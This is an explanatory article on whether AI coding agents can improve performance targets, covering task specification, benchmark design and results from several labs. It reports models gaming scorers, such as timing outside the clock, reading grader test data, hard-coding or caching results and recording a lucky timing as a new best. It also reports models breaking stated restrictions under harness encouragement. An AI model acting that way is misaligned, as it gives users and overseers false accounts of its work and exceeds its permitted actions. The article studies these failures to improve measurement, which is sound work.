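# Can AI coding agents improve a stated performance target on their own, and what happens when the task is underspecified?

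## What makes a performance task well specified

Performance optimisation means changing a program so that it does the same job in less time or on fewer machines. Programmers have long done this by hand. They run the program, find the slowest part, rewrite it and check that nothing broke. Coding agents can now do the same. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps.

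A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software around it, called a harness, to act on a computer. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are harnesses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command in the terminal. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

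In performance work, the agent runs a more specific loop. It times the program, finds the slow part (often with a profiler, a tool that records how long each function runs), edits that part, runs the tests and times the program again. It keeps the edit if the new version is faster and still passes the tests, and otherwise goes back to the old version. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a set of twelve optimisation tasks for agents, calls this the profile-patch-verify loop.

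In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy drew a lot of attention to the loop with autoresearch, a small system in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. According to kobybibas (2026), the repository holds only three files: the data handling and evaluation code, which the agent may not edit; the training script, the only file it may edit; and the instructions. Each experiment has a time limit, and the agent discards any change that does not improve the score. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster.

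Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, then used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's twenty-year-old software for filling web page templates with data. After about 120 experiments, Liquid was 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison (2026), in *Shopify/liquid*, gave much of the credit to 974 unit tests (small automated checks of the program's behaviour) and a script that measured speed, both in place before the agent started. Willison wrote that "make it faster" becomes an actionable goal with such a script.

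### The four parts

Karpathy and Lütke had both made several decisions on the agent's behalf. A performance task is well specified when the person setting it has settled four things:

- the metric: which number should improve, and how to compute it
- the workload: the inputs and operations on which to measure that number
- the behaviour to preserve: what the program must still do, and how exactly
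- the permitted edits: which files, settings and hardware the agent may change or use

Some benchmarks for agents now specify all of this. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 32 scientific programs, each with a workload, correctness requirements, timing boundaries (when the clock starts and stops) and a list of permitted edits. Everyday requests are rarely so complete. For example, "The search page is slow, can you fix it?" includes at most one of these four items.

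This raises the questions of how much coding agents improve performance when a task specifies all four parts, and what goes wrong when it leaves one out.

### The metric

Suppose a server can answer one request in 100 milliseconds, or process eight together, as a batch, in 400 milliseconds. It completes 10 requests a second one at a time and 20 a second in batches. Batching therefore doubles the throughput, the work completed per unit of time, but quadruples the latency, the time one request takes from start to finish.

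An agent told to "make it faster" could therefore turn batching on, or turn it off if it was already on, and report a large improvement either way. The owner of an overnight job that labels ten million photographs wants batching, but someone typing into a chat window probably does not. A usable metric would be something like "the most requests per second, with 99% answered within 300 milliseconds", which rules out the batch of eight and leaves the agent to look for a smaller one.

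The figures above also assume that eight requests are always waiting, so the metric depends on the workload. If requests arrive evenly at five a second, the first request in each batch waits 1.4 seconds for the eighth to arrive and then another 0.4 seconds for processing. Batching gains nothing in return, because the server can keep up without it. At 15 requests a second, the server cannot keep up without batching. Its queue grows by five requests every second, so batching soon gives lower latency too.

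Even when a task specifies which quantity to measure, it also needs to specify how to average it across tests. The usual unit is the speedup, the baseline's running time divided by the new running time, so 2× means half the time. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that gives agents performance tests because these are less ambiguous than written bug reports, explains how the geometric mean can mislead. If a change makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, the speedups are 1,000 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 10, which looks like a large improvement even though half of the tests got much slower. GSO therefore uses the harmonic mean, which is about 0.2 for the same two numbers.

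### Amdahl's law

It also matters how much of the program the number covers. Say a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 40 of them in one function. If an agent makes that function ten times faster, it takes 4 seconds, but the rest of the program still takes 60. The total is now 64 seconds, so the whole program is only about 1.56× faster.

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl. If a share p of the running time becomes s times faster, the overall speedup is

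1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.4 and s = 10, the overall speedup is 1/0.64, or about 1.56×. Even if the function took no time, the other 60 seconds would remain, so the speedup can't exceed about 1.67×.

Because of this law, the agent has to measure again after every edit. The function that took 40% of the time now takes about 6%, so making it another ten times faster would save less than four seconds. "10× faster" and "1.56× faster" can both accurately describe the same edit, the first for the function and the second for the program. Liu and colleagues time each program's whole workflow, apart from one-time setup and building, so a faster piece counts only in proportion to its share of that time.

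### The workload

A workload can be too small to reveal a difference in speed. An algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the input size is much faster on large inputs than one whose time grows with the cube, but on an input of size four both finish in microseconds, with no noticeable difference. This is a common defect in older benchmarks. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 1,538 programs that four benchmarks presented as faster versions of standard solutions, and ran both versions 30 times each. Only 94 of these programs, or 6.11%, were faster by a statistically significant margin.

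The team then read 308 of the remaining programs by hand and found no change that could affect speed in 99 of them. The other 209 contained a plausible improvement, such as a better algorithm or data structure, but the benchmark's inputs did not exercise it. When the researchers had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 of the failed cases, about a quarter of the programs turned out to be significantly faster.

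A workload that never changes causes the opposite problem. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 722 short, computation-heavy routines called kernels. When the researchers fixed the inputs as an experiment, one agent's program stored its result and returned the stored copy whenever it saw the same input again. The measured speedup was 5,309×. On new inputs it was 20×, which is still a good result and the more useful figure. The usual defence is to judge the final program on held-out inputs, which the agent does not see while it works.

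Fitting a program to its workload can still be good engineering, for example when a company's database answers the same three queries all day. Cui and colleagues observe that a change can be valid specialisation on one workload and a benchmark shortcut on another. It is impossible to tell which from the code alone, so the person setting the task has to state whether the workload is the entire job or a sample of a larger one.

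### The behaviour to preserve

Every performance task needs a way to check that the new version still works, because otherwise an agent could meet the target with a program that returns nothing. In practice, this nearly always means tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. An agent can run thousands of tests after each edit without asking anyone.

Checking a program's output requires a source of expected results. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) defines a test oracle as a mechanism for verifying a system's output on specific inputs, and the test oracle problem as the difficulty of doing so automatically. It also lists partial remedies. The problem is severe for brand-new software, since nobody may have written down the right answers. It is easier for optimisation because a working program already exists. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in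 Practice* (2024) includes two methods that apply directly to optimisation. One checks that a test which passed on the old version also passes on the new one. The other runs the program and a reference implementation on the same random inputs and compares their outputs.

Both methods still only sample the program's behaviour. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A test suite covers only a tiny fraction of them, so passing it does not prove that two programs are equivalent.

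Budanaz and colleagues found an example of this gap in a kernel that searches a list for a match. The agents could read the code that generated the practice inputs, which always put the only match in the same region of the list, although the task did not require it. Twelve final answers searched that region first. They passed on every input the visible generator could produce but gave wrong results whenever a match came earlier in the list. The researchers noticed because their hidden generator always includes an earlier match.

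People can also disagree about what counts as the same behaviour. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. For example, engineers may disagree about whether a faster query must return its rows in the old order if nobody ever promised that order but another program may depend on it.

The simplest way to check a program's output against an oracle is to require an exact match. This works well for text, integers and true-or-false answers. It works badly for decimal numbers, because computers round them after every operation and the order of operations affects the rounding. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Splitting a long sum across several processor cores also changes the order, so requiring an exact match could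 rule out a useful optimisation.

Benchmarks handle this with numerical tolerances. HPCAgent-Bench accepts a value if it differs from the reference value by at most atol + rtol × |reference|, where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol a relative one. For sums, the benchmark scales the fixed allowance with the square root of the number of terms, because rounding errors partly cancel. A sum of a million terms therefore gets a thousand times the fixed allowance of a single term. The benchmark also limits the error of the output as a whole, in case many small deviations add up.

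Choosing the tolerance takes knowledge of the subject. In one Accelerate Bench run, on the simulation program SIESTA, a compiler flag that enables all of the processor's instructions changed 662 of 868 output values. The differences came from an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding step instead of two, and they disappeared when that instruction was disabled. A physicist has to judge whether such differences matter, and a test suite can check for this only if a physicist's judgment is already built into the tests.

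The strictest option is a formal proof, a computer-checkable mathematical argument that two programs agree on every possible input, including those that sampling misses. But someone must first define precisely what "agree" means, including how to treat rounding, and a proof of the wrong statement doesn't help. HPCAgent-Bench, PERFOPT-Bench and Accelerate Bench all rely on tests with hidden inputs instead.

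### The permitted edits

An agent may improve the metric on the right workload, with correct output, and still make a change nobody wanted. In HPCAgent-Bench, two programs in a test of ordinary processor (CPU) code loaded the driver for the graphics processor (GPU) on the same chip and ran the computation there. Their answers were correct and the measured times were real, but the benchmark flagged them because it was measuring CPU code. An engineer who only wanted faster results and had an idle GPU might have welcomed the change.

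Other cases are less debatable. On a climate-model task in PERFOPT-Bench, one agent achieved an apparent 110× improvement by substituting a build artifact (a file produced by compiling the program), and Cui and colleagues rejected the result. After finding several such shortcuts, they added an explicit contract to the task descriptions. It requires agents to treat the benchmark file as a black box and forbids them from hard-coding expected results or random seeds, or intercepting the functions that print and measure time. It also requires dictionary lookups to return values the program actually inserted, not values derived from the key, probably because an agent had tried that shortcut.

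Such lists tend to grow one incident at a time, so they are probably never complete. Cui and colleagues did not treat passing the hidden tests as sufficient, and had an expert review the agent's work wherever a speedup looked suspicious. Narrow limits can also block legitimate improvements. For instance, a rule against changing the build files also rules out better compiler settings.

### Timing noise

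Timing the same program twice gives different results, which the discussion so far has not accounted for. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, list the usual causes: how the operating system schedules programs, the state of the processor's caches, competition for memory and differences between machines. When Liu and colleagues ran all 32 unmodified Accelerate Bench programs through their own scorer, the measured "speedups" ranged from 0.923× to 1.017×.

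Variation between measurements hardly matters for large gains, but it can account for all of a small one. Chen and colleagues replayed the expert-written improvements from SWE-Perf, another benchmark, on four types of cloud machine. The median change in running time was 0.03%, while the change measured for the same improvement typically varied by 1.41 percentage points between replays. Only 11 of the 140 improvements met the benchmark's own standard in every replay.

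Timing noise is a particular problem for an agent that tries many edits and keeps the fastest. If an agent times 100 edits once each, none of them affects speed, and the timings have a standard deviation of about 2%, the fastest will look about 5% faster than it is on average. The agent would then report a 5% improvement that doesn't exist. Comparing the fastest of ten runs of the new program with a single run of the old one also makes the new program look faster than it is. Comparing the fastest run of each is fairer, since most interference only adds time, but it measures performance under good conditions rather than typical ones.

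The remedy is to time the chosen version again, many times, alongside the baseline. HPCAgent-Bench compares the median running times, then applies a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of timings ranks consistently below the other. If the difference could easily be due to chance, the benchmark records the speedup as 1×.

An agent's results can vary between attempts, even when each result is timed repeatedly. Budanaz and colleagues gave the same model the same kernel 20 times, at a setting that allows some randomness in its output. Its solutions used four algorithms, and the results ranged from 0.51×, about half the original speed, to 100×. The best of those 20 results, even if measured accurately, would be a poor prediction of the next attempt.

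## Making AI training code run faster

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given successive new models the same optimisation task. Each model receives code that trains a small language model on a CPU and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Anthropic sets nearly everything in advance, so the results show how far agents get when they don't have to guess what the user wants.

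To train a language model, a program has it predict each next word or piece of a word in some text, measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. It then repeats these steps with more text. Most of the time goes into multiplying large tables of numbers. Training the biggest models takes the same kind of arithmetic, but on thousands of specialised chips. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which covers the model's abilities and risks, therefore presents the task as a direct measure of a model's potential to speed up language model training.

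### From 3× to almost 70×

An expert's reference solution runs 4× as fast as the starting code, and Anthropic estimates that a speedup of this size takes a person four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 averaged 16.53× six months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives 34× for Opus 4.6 and 51.91× for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

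A speedup this large is possible because the gains from independent improvements multiply. Suppose the starting code uses one of the CPU's eight cores, handles one number per instruction and keeps fetching the same data from memory. Spreading the work over all the cores might make it 6× faster, using instructions that process eight numbers at once another 5×, and using memory better another 1.7×. Together, these changes would make the code 51× faster. The figures are invented, but all three techniques are standard.

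Speedups get harder to find as a program improves, so Mythos Preview did not necessarily do thirteen times the expert's work. For a second task, in which the model optimises a single kernel, Anthropic estimates that a person would need one hour to reach a 4× speedup, eight hours to reach 200× and forty hours to reach 300×. Going from 4× to 200× would therefore take seven hours, and going from 200× to 300× would take another 32 but cut the remaining running time by only a third.

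Mythos Preview's best speedup on the kernel over several attempts was 399.42×. The training figures are averages, so the two columns below are not directly comparable.

| Model | Training code (average speedup) | Kernel (best speedup) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 252.42× |
| Opus 4.6 | 34× | 190× |
| Mythos Preview | 51.91× | 399.42× |
| Opus 4.7 | 50.67× | 371.75× |
| Mythos 5 | 69.61× | 430.93× |
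| Opus 5 | 68.54× | 449.46× |

The harness also affects the speedup. Opus 4.6 sped up the kernel 190× with Anthropic's standard harness and 427× with an experimental one, a difference larger than those between most of the models in the table.

The last three rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. The training score tripled in about five months, between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, then rose by only a third over the next three months. The models may be improving more slowly, or there may be little room left to make the program faster.

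Anthropic once used these tasks as evidence that its models could not yet do serious AI research, but they cannot provide that evidence once a model beats the experts. Anthropic did not run them for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. High scores are also weak evidence of ability on vaguer work, since Anthropic's staff listed week-long ambiguous tasks among Mythos Preview's weaknesses. Other training-speed tests still distinguish between the newest models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun task and information from Anthropic.

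### Two ways to get a false speedup

In some trials, Mythos Preview raised its training score without making the training any faster. The scoring code measures a program by timing a function. The model moved all the relevant computation into another function, which the program called while the clock was not running, so the timed function only had to look up the finished result. If the computation takes ten seconds and the lookup takes a millionth of a second, the measured speedup would be ten-million-fold, but the user would still wait ten seconds.

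A correctness check can't catch this, because the output is correct. Held-out inputs would probably not help either, since the problem is what the timer measures. In a forecasting task from the same set, the model found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic had not seen earlier models take either shortcut in these tests.

Anthropic's software searches the full record of each trial for cheating, refusals and technical faults. Anthropic excluded every trial with such a problem from the scores, and people checked the top-scoring trials by hand, which would include the one behind the 399.42× kernel score. The training average also includes trials that people may not have checked.

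Leaving trials out also changes what an average means. If a model cheats in four trials out of ten, the average of the other six measures the speed of its legitimate programs, but a person who runs the agent once has a 40% chance of getting a useless program.

The second case comes from everyday use inside Anthropic rather than from the test. A user had asked Mythos Preview to speed up some code. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with names like "grind" and "finalgrind", in which it timed identical code again in the hope of a lower result. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, yet recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best.

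The difference is 1.4%, or roughly two standard deviations. If the timings follow a bell curve, about one run in 44 falls that far below the average by chance, so 160 runs should produce three or four such runs. The model's notes described the result as "same code, lucky measurement", so a better grasp of statistics would not have prevented the problem, but counting only the median timing, as HPCAgent-Bench does, would have.

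### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind presented an earlier system for this kind of work, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. In Anthropic's test the agent itself decides what to try next and when to stop. In AlphaEvolve, ordinary software runs the search and calls language models only to propose changes. According to Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it. The system then repeats four steps:

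1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt together with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes changes to one of the programs. A small, fast model supplies many proposals and a stronger one supplies fewer, better ones.
3. The system runs the changed program and scores it, starting with cheap tests so that bad programs drop out early.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database.

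When choosing programs in the first step, the system favours those with high scores but also keeps some that work differently. If it always built on the current best program, it could get stuck, because a slower program may use an approach that becomes faster after two or three more changes. Researchers call such systems evolutionary because this process resembles natural selection.

AlphaEvolve improved a program that helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if many of its processor cores are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores how well a job suits a machine. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and had been in use for over a year when Google announced it.

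AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel multiplies matrices, the large tables of numbers mentioned above. The chip's fastest memory can hold only small pieces of a matrix, so the kernel's speed depends on how the program divides the matrix. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing matrices than with the rule Google's engineers had designed. Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

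Google measured these gains on its own systems, and the scheduling formula also held up over long use in production. But the gains are hard to generalise from. In a July analysis, METR (2026) cautioned that contributions like AlphaEvolve's are difficult to compare with human effort, and that people mostly report the successes. Nobody outside Google knows how many other programs AlphaEvolve worked on without finding anything useful.

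### Why one result is 52× and another 1%

Most of the difference between 52× and 1% comes from the starting code and from how much of the total running time the agent could affect.

Headroom is the gap between a program's current speed and the highest speed its hardware allows. A program that uses 1% of a chip's capacity for arithmetic could run 100 times faster. If a program already uses half of that capacity, no agent can more than double its speed unless the job can be done with less arithmetic. A simple training program for a CPU can be very far from the limit. But Google's engineers had worked for years on the code that trains Gemini, because every percent of lost speed costs the company a great deal of money.

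Amdahl's law explains the rest. Making a kernel 1.23× as fast cuts its running time by about 19%. If that cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. In Anthropic's test, the agent is allowed to work on the whole training program. A 52× speedup is possible only if the parts left unimproved took at most 1/52 of the original running time, or just under 2%.

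Anthropic has tested the effect of the starting code fairly directly. Its July tests included a harder version of the training task, which begins with reference code that is already optimised. Opus 5 averaged 14.19× on this version and Mythos 5 averaged 8.36×, while both got almost 70× on the original. If the reference code is the expert's 4× solution, Opus 5 finished about 57× ahead of the original starting code. That is not far from its 68.54×, so the later start explains most of the drop. Mythos 5 finished only about 33× ahead, half its usual result. (The harder version also has a more neutral prompt, which may have played a part.)

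The two models perform almost equally on the original task but very differently on the harder one. This suggests that the slower growth in the table above is at least partly due to the original task, because the models are getting close to the fastest program they could write for it.

Agents had even less room for improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. One branch counts training steps, or passes through the training loop, instead of time, and lets competitors change only the method that adjusts the model's numbers and a few related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let Codex and Claude Code work on this branch for two weeks in May. The agents carried out about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a powerful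 Nvidia chip. They cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 later runs by 18 models and gives each model's best result as a share of the gap between the starting point and the human record. The published shares imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600. Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps and closing 81.7% of the gap. It made about half of that improvement in its first day and needed more than a week for the rest.

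A small percentage speedup on a large job can still save more computing time than a many-fold speedup on a small one. If a training run occupies 10,000 chips for 100 days, shortening it by 1% saves 10,000 chip-days. Making a one-hour program on a single CPU 52× as fast saves about 59 minutes per run.

### A plain agent with a scoring script

Since AlphaEvolve, other groups have built evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such systems are necessary. They gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a problem description, a simple starting solution and a script that scored solutions and checked their validity.

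The three problems are mathematical ones that researchers often use to test evolutionary systems. The score is a mathematical quantity instead of a running time, but the agent's loop is the same. In one problem, the agent has to fit 26 non-overlapping circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent reached 2.63598844, against a previous best of 2.63598308 from ThetaEvolve. It also beat the published results on the other two problems. The three margins were only between about one part in a billion and one part in 65,000, so the experiment is better evidence that a plain agent can match the specialized systems than that it surpasses them.

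The agent worked for 88 hours in total, and the circle problem also shows that it had room to improve. The starting arrangement scored 0.96. Standard optimisation methods raised the score to 2.50, which the agent called good, and it was ready to stop. The researchers then told it that the record was 2.6359 and that they believed it could win. It switched to other methods, searched the web and found a discussion that recommended adjusting the circles' positions and sizes together, which raised the score to 2.619. It gained the last 0.017 by repeatedly disturbing the arrangement slightly and repairing it.

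The agent also stopped early on the Erdős minimum overlap problem, which concerns dividing a list of whole numbers into two equal sets. It described its solution with a step function, announced a final result and reported that no small change could improve it. The researchers asked for more rounds and "larger improvements". Within minutes the agent found that a function with more steps scored better, and its lead over the published record eventually grew sevenfold.

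Liu and colleagues call this technique aspiration prompting and conclude that agents settle for results that look good enough. The records clearly show agents stopping early, but it is less clear that a higher target fixed the problem. The message about the circles revealed that a much better score existed, whereas the message about the Erdős problem gave no number. Perhaps "keep going" would have worked as well. The researchers did not compare different messages, and they warn that another run on the same problem might turn out differently.

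Web access also complicates the comparison, because the evolutionary systems may not have had the same information. The plain agent was wasteful. On the third problem it tried one method more than 15 times over 586 messages, with poor results, because it kept losing track of what it had already tried. AlphaEvolve has a database partly to keep a record of past attempts. On the Erdős problem, the plain agent started 174 background jobs and never read almost 60% of the notices that they had finished.

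The agent did notice one false gain. On the circle problem, an optimisation method scored better by exploiting the small numerical tolerance in the validity check, so the circles no longer quite fitted. The agent worked out why the score had risen and corrected the solution.

Encouraging an agent to continue can also lead it to ignore instructions, as Anthropic found with its kernel task. Two versions of the task restricted which optimisations the model could make. Anthropic's harness repeatedly encourages the model to consider whether it can do more, and this often led models to break the restrictions. The grader accepted the forbidden optimisations, so the scores reflected both skill and willingness to ignore instructions. By the release of Opus 4.5, Anthropic no longer considered either restricted version a reliable measure and reported only the unrestricted version.

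## Speeding up 32 scientific programs with no known answer

Accelerate Bench gives an agent a working program and eight hours to make it faster, with no reference solution for comparison. Nobody knows in advance how much faster the program can become or which part of it to change. Many other benchmarks do have a reference. GSO and SWE-fficiency, for example, compare an agent's work with an official improved version of the same program, as Chen and colleagues describe. Anthropic's training task also came with an expert's solution, so Anthropic knew from the start that at least a 4× speedup was possible.

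Liu and colleagues, who work at Tencent and four universities, took the applications and themes for their 32 tasks from six supercomputing competitions, most of them for students. The programs include simulations of molecules, oceans and quantum circuits, as well as tools for assembling genomes and searching for pulsars. The competition jobs typically run for hours on several machines, so the researchers shrank the inputs until each job fitted on one machine with four or eight processor cores. This let an agent test many versions of a program within its eight hours.

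### From public test to private verifier

One task uses SU2, a set of open-source C++ programs mainly for computational fluid dynamics, the calculation of how air and other fluids flow. The agent has to speed up a simulation of air moving past the NACA 0012, an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) that also appears in SU2's *Quick Start* tutorial. The program divides the space around the airfoil into 10,216 small elements and updates its estimate of the flow 250 times. A valid run must complete all 250 updates and write five full snapshots of the flow, so the agent can't save time by stopping early or writing less.

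The task then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent edits the solver, the libraries it uses or the compiler settings. The rest of SU2 is off limits.
2. It calls a public test as often as it likes. The test rebuilds the program, runs it on a few inputs (usually two) and checks the results. In most tasks it also reports the speedup. The agent can't see the checking code.
3. After the agent has finished, a separate verifier rebuilds the submitted files and runs them on private inputs, usually four. For SU2 these include other air speeds and other angles between the wing and the air.
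4. The verifier times the original and the new program alternately on the same machine and computes the score.

Liu and colleagues tested the verifier on two of the other tasks with eight deliberately invalid programs, including one that skipped a step of text generation and one that stopped a calculation after a single round. The verifier rejected all eight. Liu and colleagues did not report such a test for the remaining 30 tasks.

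### The score

If the final program is correct, its score on a task is

max(0, 1 − T/B)

where T is the new running time and B is the baseline's. An incorrect program scores zero. The score is therefore the share of the running time that the agent saved. At 2×, T is half of B, so the score is 0.5. At 10×, T is a tenth of B and the score is 0.9. An agent's overall score is its average over the 32 tasks, as a percentage.

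The best agent scored 67.4%. If each of the 32 programs originally took an hour, the full set would now take about 10.4 hours instead of 32, provided the user keeps the original wherever the new version is wrong or slower. That is an overall speedup of about 3.1×, which is also the harmonic mean of the individual speedups.

Very large speedups add little to this score. Going from 10× to 100× adds 0.09, about as much as going from 1× to 1.1×. That is reasonable if the goal is to save hours, since a 10× speedup already removes 90% of the running time, but less so if a scientist wants to run a hundred times as many simulations.

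Caution can be worthwhile because incorrect programs score zero. In one SU2 run, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash compared two preconditioners, methods that make a set of equations easier to solve. In its own timings, the version with the Jacobi preconditioner took 3.03 seconds and the version with the LU-SGS preconditioner took 4.30 seconds. The task allows an error of up to 0.003, and the Jacobi version's error was about 0.0002 on both public inputs. But when the agent increased the number of Jacobi iterations from 12 to 15, the error on one input rose sevenfold while the error on the other fell. The agent could not predict the error on inputs it had not seen, so it submitted the slower LU-SGS version, which passed and scored 0.456.

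If the Jacobi version had kept its advantage on the private inputs, it would have scored about 0.62. Submitting it would have raised the expected score only if its chance of passing was above roughly 74%. Nobody ran it on the private inputs, so it is unclear whether the caution lowered the score. An engineer who needs reliable airfoil simulations might well have made the same choice.

### Results for 16 agents

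Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents, each a model paired with a harness, and ran each once on every task. Of the 512 outcomes, 472 were correct, and 346 of those were at least 1.25× faster than the original. The table shows seven of the agents.

| Agent | Overall score | Tasks at least 1.25× faster | At least 2× | At least 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 32 | 23 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 27 | 22 | 5 |
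| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 25 | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 24 | 17 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 22 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 24 | 8 | 1 |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The two Claude agents made at least 22 programs twice as fast, while the other fourteen managed this on 8 to 17. Those fourteen produced 412 correct programs, but 125 of them were less than 1.25× faster than the original. The Claude agents produced only one such program between them. (Tencent also makes Hy3 and the model in fifth place, Hy4-Preview, so the company's own models did not come out on top.)

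Writing correct programs and writing fast ones were fairly separate skills. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was correct on all 32 tasks but scored lower than Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was correct on 28. Terra achieved a speedup of at least 1.25× on slightly more tasks, but Kimi K3 reached 2× on 13 tasks and Terra on only eight.

Either Kimi K3 or Terra could be more useful, depending on whether the user can detect a wrong answer. With a good verifier, which the score assumes, a wrong program wastes only the time spent on it, because the user can go back to the original. Without one, Kimi K3's four failures could end up in somebody's research, and Terra would be the safer choice.

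### Three runs that ended early

Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored higher if Anthropic's safety classifiers had not stopped three of its runs. The classifiers screen requests to the model, and they flagged these sessions as cybersecurity or biology content. These were very probably false alarms, since the tasks were a pulsar search, a plasma simulation and a method for simplifying graphs. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Refusals and fallback* documentation that harmless work can trigger both categories.

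Claude Code normally switches to another Claude model after such a refusal. It could not do so in the experiment because the researchers' setup sent every request to the model under test. They scored the three runs as zero. On the other 29 tasks, Opus 5.5 averaged 65.6%, close to Sonnet 5.5's score on all 32.

The zeros are a fair result for a user who has no fallback model, but they don't measure how well Opus 5.5 optimises code. Using Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks as a substitute for a fallback model's gives an overall score of 65.2%, so most of the gap between the two Claude agents comes from the classifiers.

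### How much of the ranking is luck

With one run per task, small differences between agents mean little. The researchers ran GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview twice more, and the agents' overall scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Part of this variation comes from measurement. Scoring the same programs again changed an agent's score by about 1.5 points, and ten of 173 programs passed one check and failed the other. In seven of those ten, the numerical error was within the tolerance in one check and outside it in the other.

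The 4.6-point gap between Kimi K3 and GPT-6.1 Terra could therefore be partly luck. Sonnet 5.5's lead over the agents from other companies is much less likely to be luck. It is 13.4 points even at the low end of the 95% intervals, though these intervals only account for variation from the choice of tasks.

The harness is harder to rule out as an explanation. The three OpenAI models ran in Codex, and all the others, including Kimi K3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, ran in Claude Code. Anthropic makes Claude Code, which may have given its own models an advantage. In Anthropic's kernel test, changing the harness more than doubled one model's speedup. Budanaz and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks because many fix a single harness and so can't isolate what each component contributes.

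Clearer task descriptions may also have helped. These results come from version 1.1 of the benchmark, for which Liu and colleagues rewrote all 32 descriptions so that each states the timing rules, tolerances, grounds for rejection and score formula. All ten models that ran in the same release on both versions scored higher on the new one, with Hy3 rising from 9.8% to 25.5%. But the researchers also fixed faults in the verifiers and moved the tests to different machines, so the new descriptions may not fully explain the gains. They warn against comparing the two versions.

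### A 30× speedup and seven stubborn programs

Some of the largest speedups came from a task derived from HPCG, a standard test for supercomputers. The supplied program solves a very large set of equations on a three-dimensional grid by starting with a guess and improving it step by step. The equations have the same form at every point of the grid, so a program can instead solve them directly by rewriting the problem as a sum of sine waves, finding the size of each wave with a single division, and converting the result back.

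GPT-6 Astra made this task 29 to 37 times faster in its three runs. Liu and colleagues wrote a direct solver after seeing how earlier agents had solved the task. Their solver was 21 to 22 times faster than the original, but a program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a fairly weak agent, was about 26 times faster under the same conditions.

The task explicitly permits a different solver, so this is a legitimate gain. But the new solver depends on the regular form of the equations, so it could not be used to model heat flow through a wall of brick, steel and foam, where the equations differ from place to place.

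On seven of the version 1.0 tasks, including the ocean model NEMO and the atmosphere model ICON, none of the twelve agents in the main results reached a 1.25× speedup. Sonnet 5.5 later reached at least 1.25× on all 32 tasks of version 1.1. The revised tasks are not identical, but the most likely explanation is that most of the seven programs could already have been made faster and the earlier agents had not found how. Without a known answer, nobody can tell how much more time a better agent would save beyond the current scores.

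### What the agents changed

Liu and colleagues studied how agents work by analysing 480 runs on version 1.0 by five models: three DeepSeek models, Grok 4.6 and Hy3. The analysis did not include either of the top two models on that version, or either Claude model, so the findings may not hold for the strongest agents.

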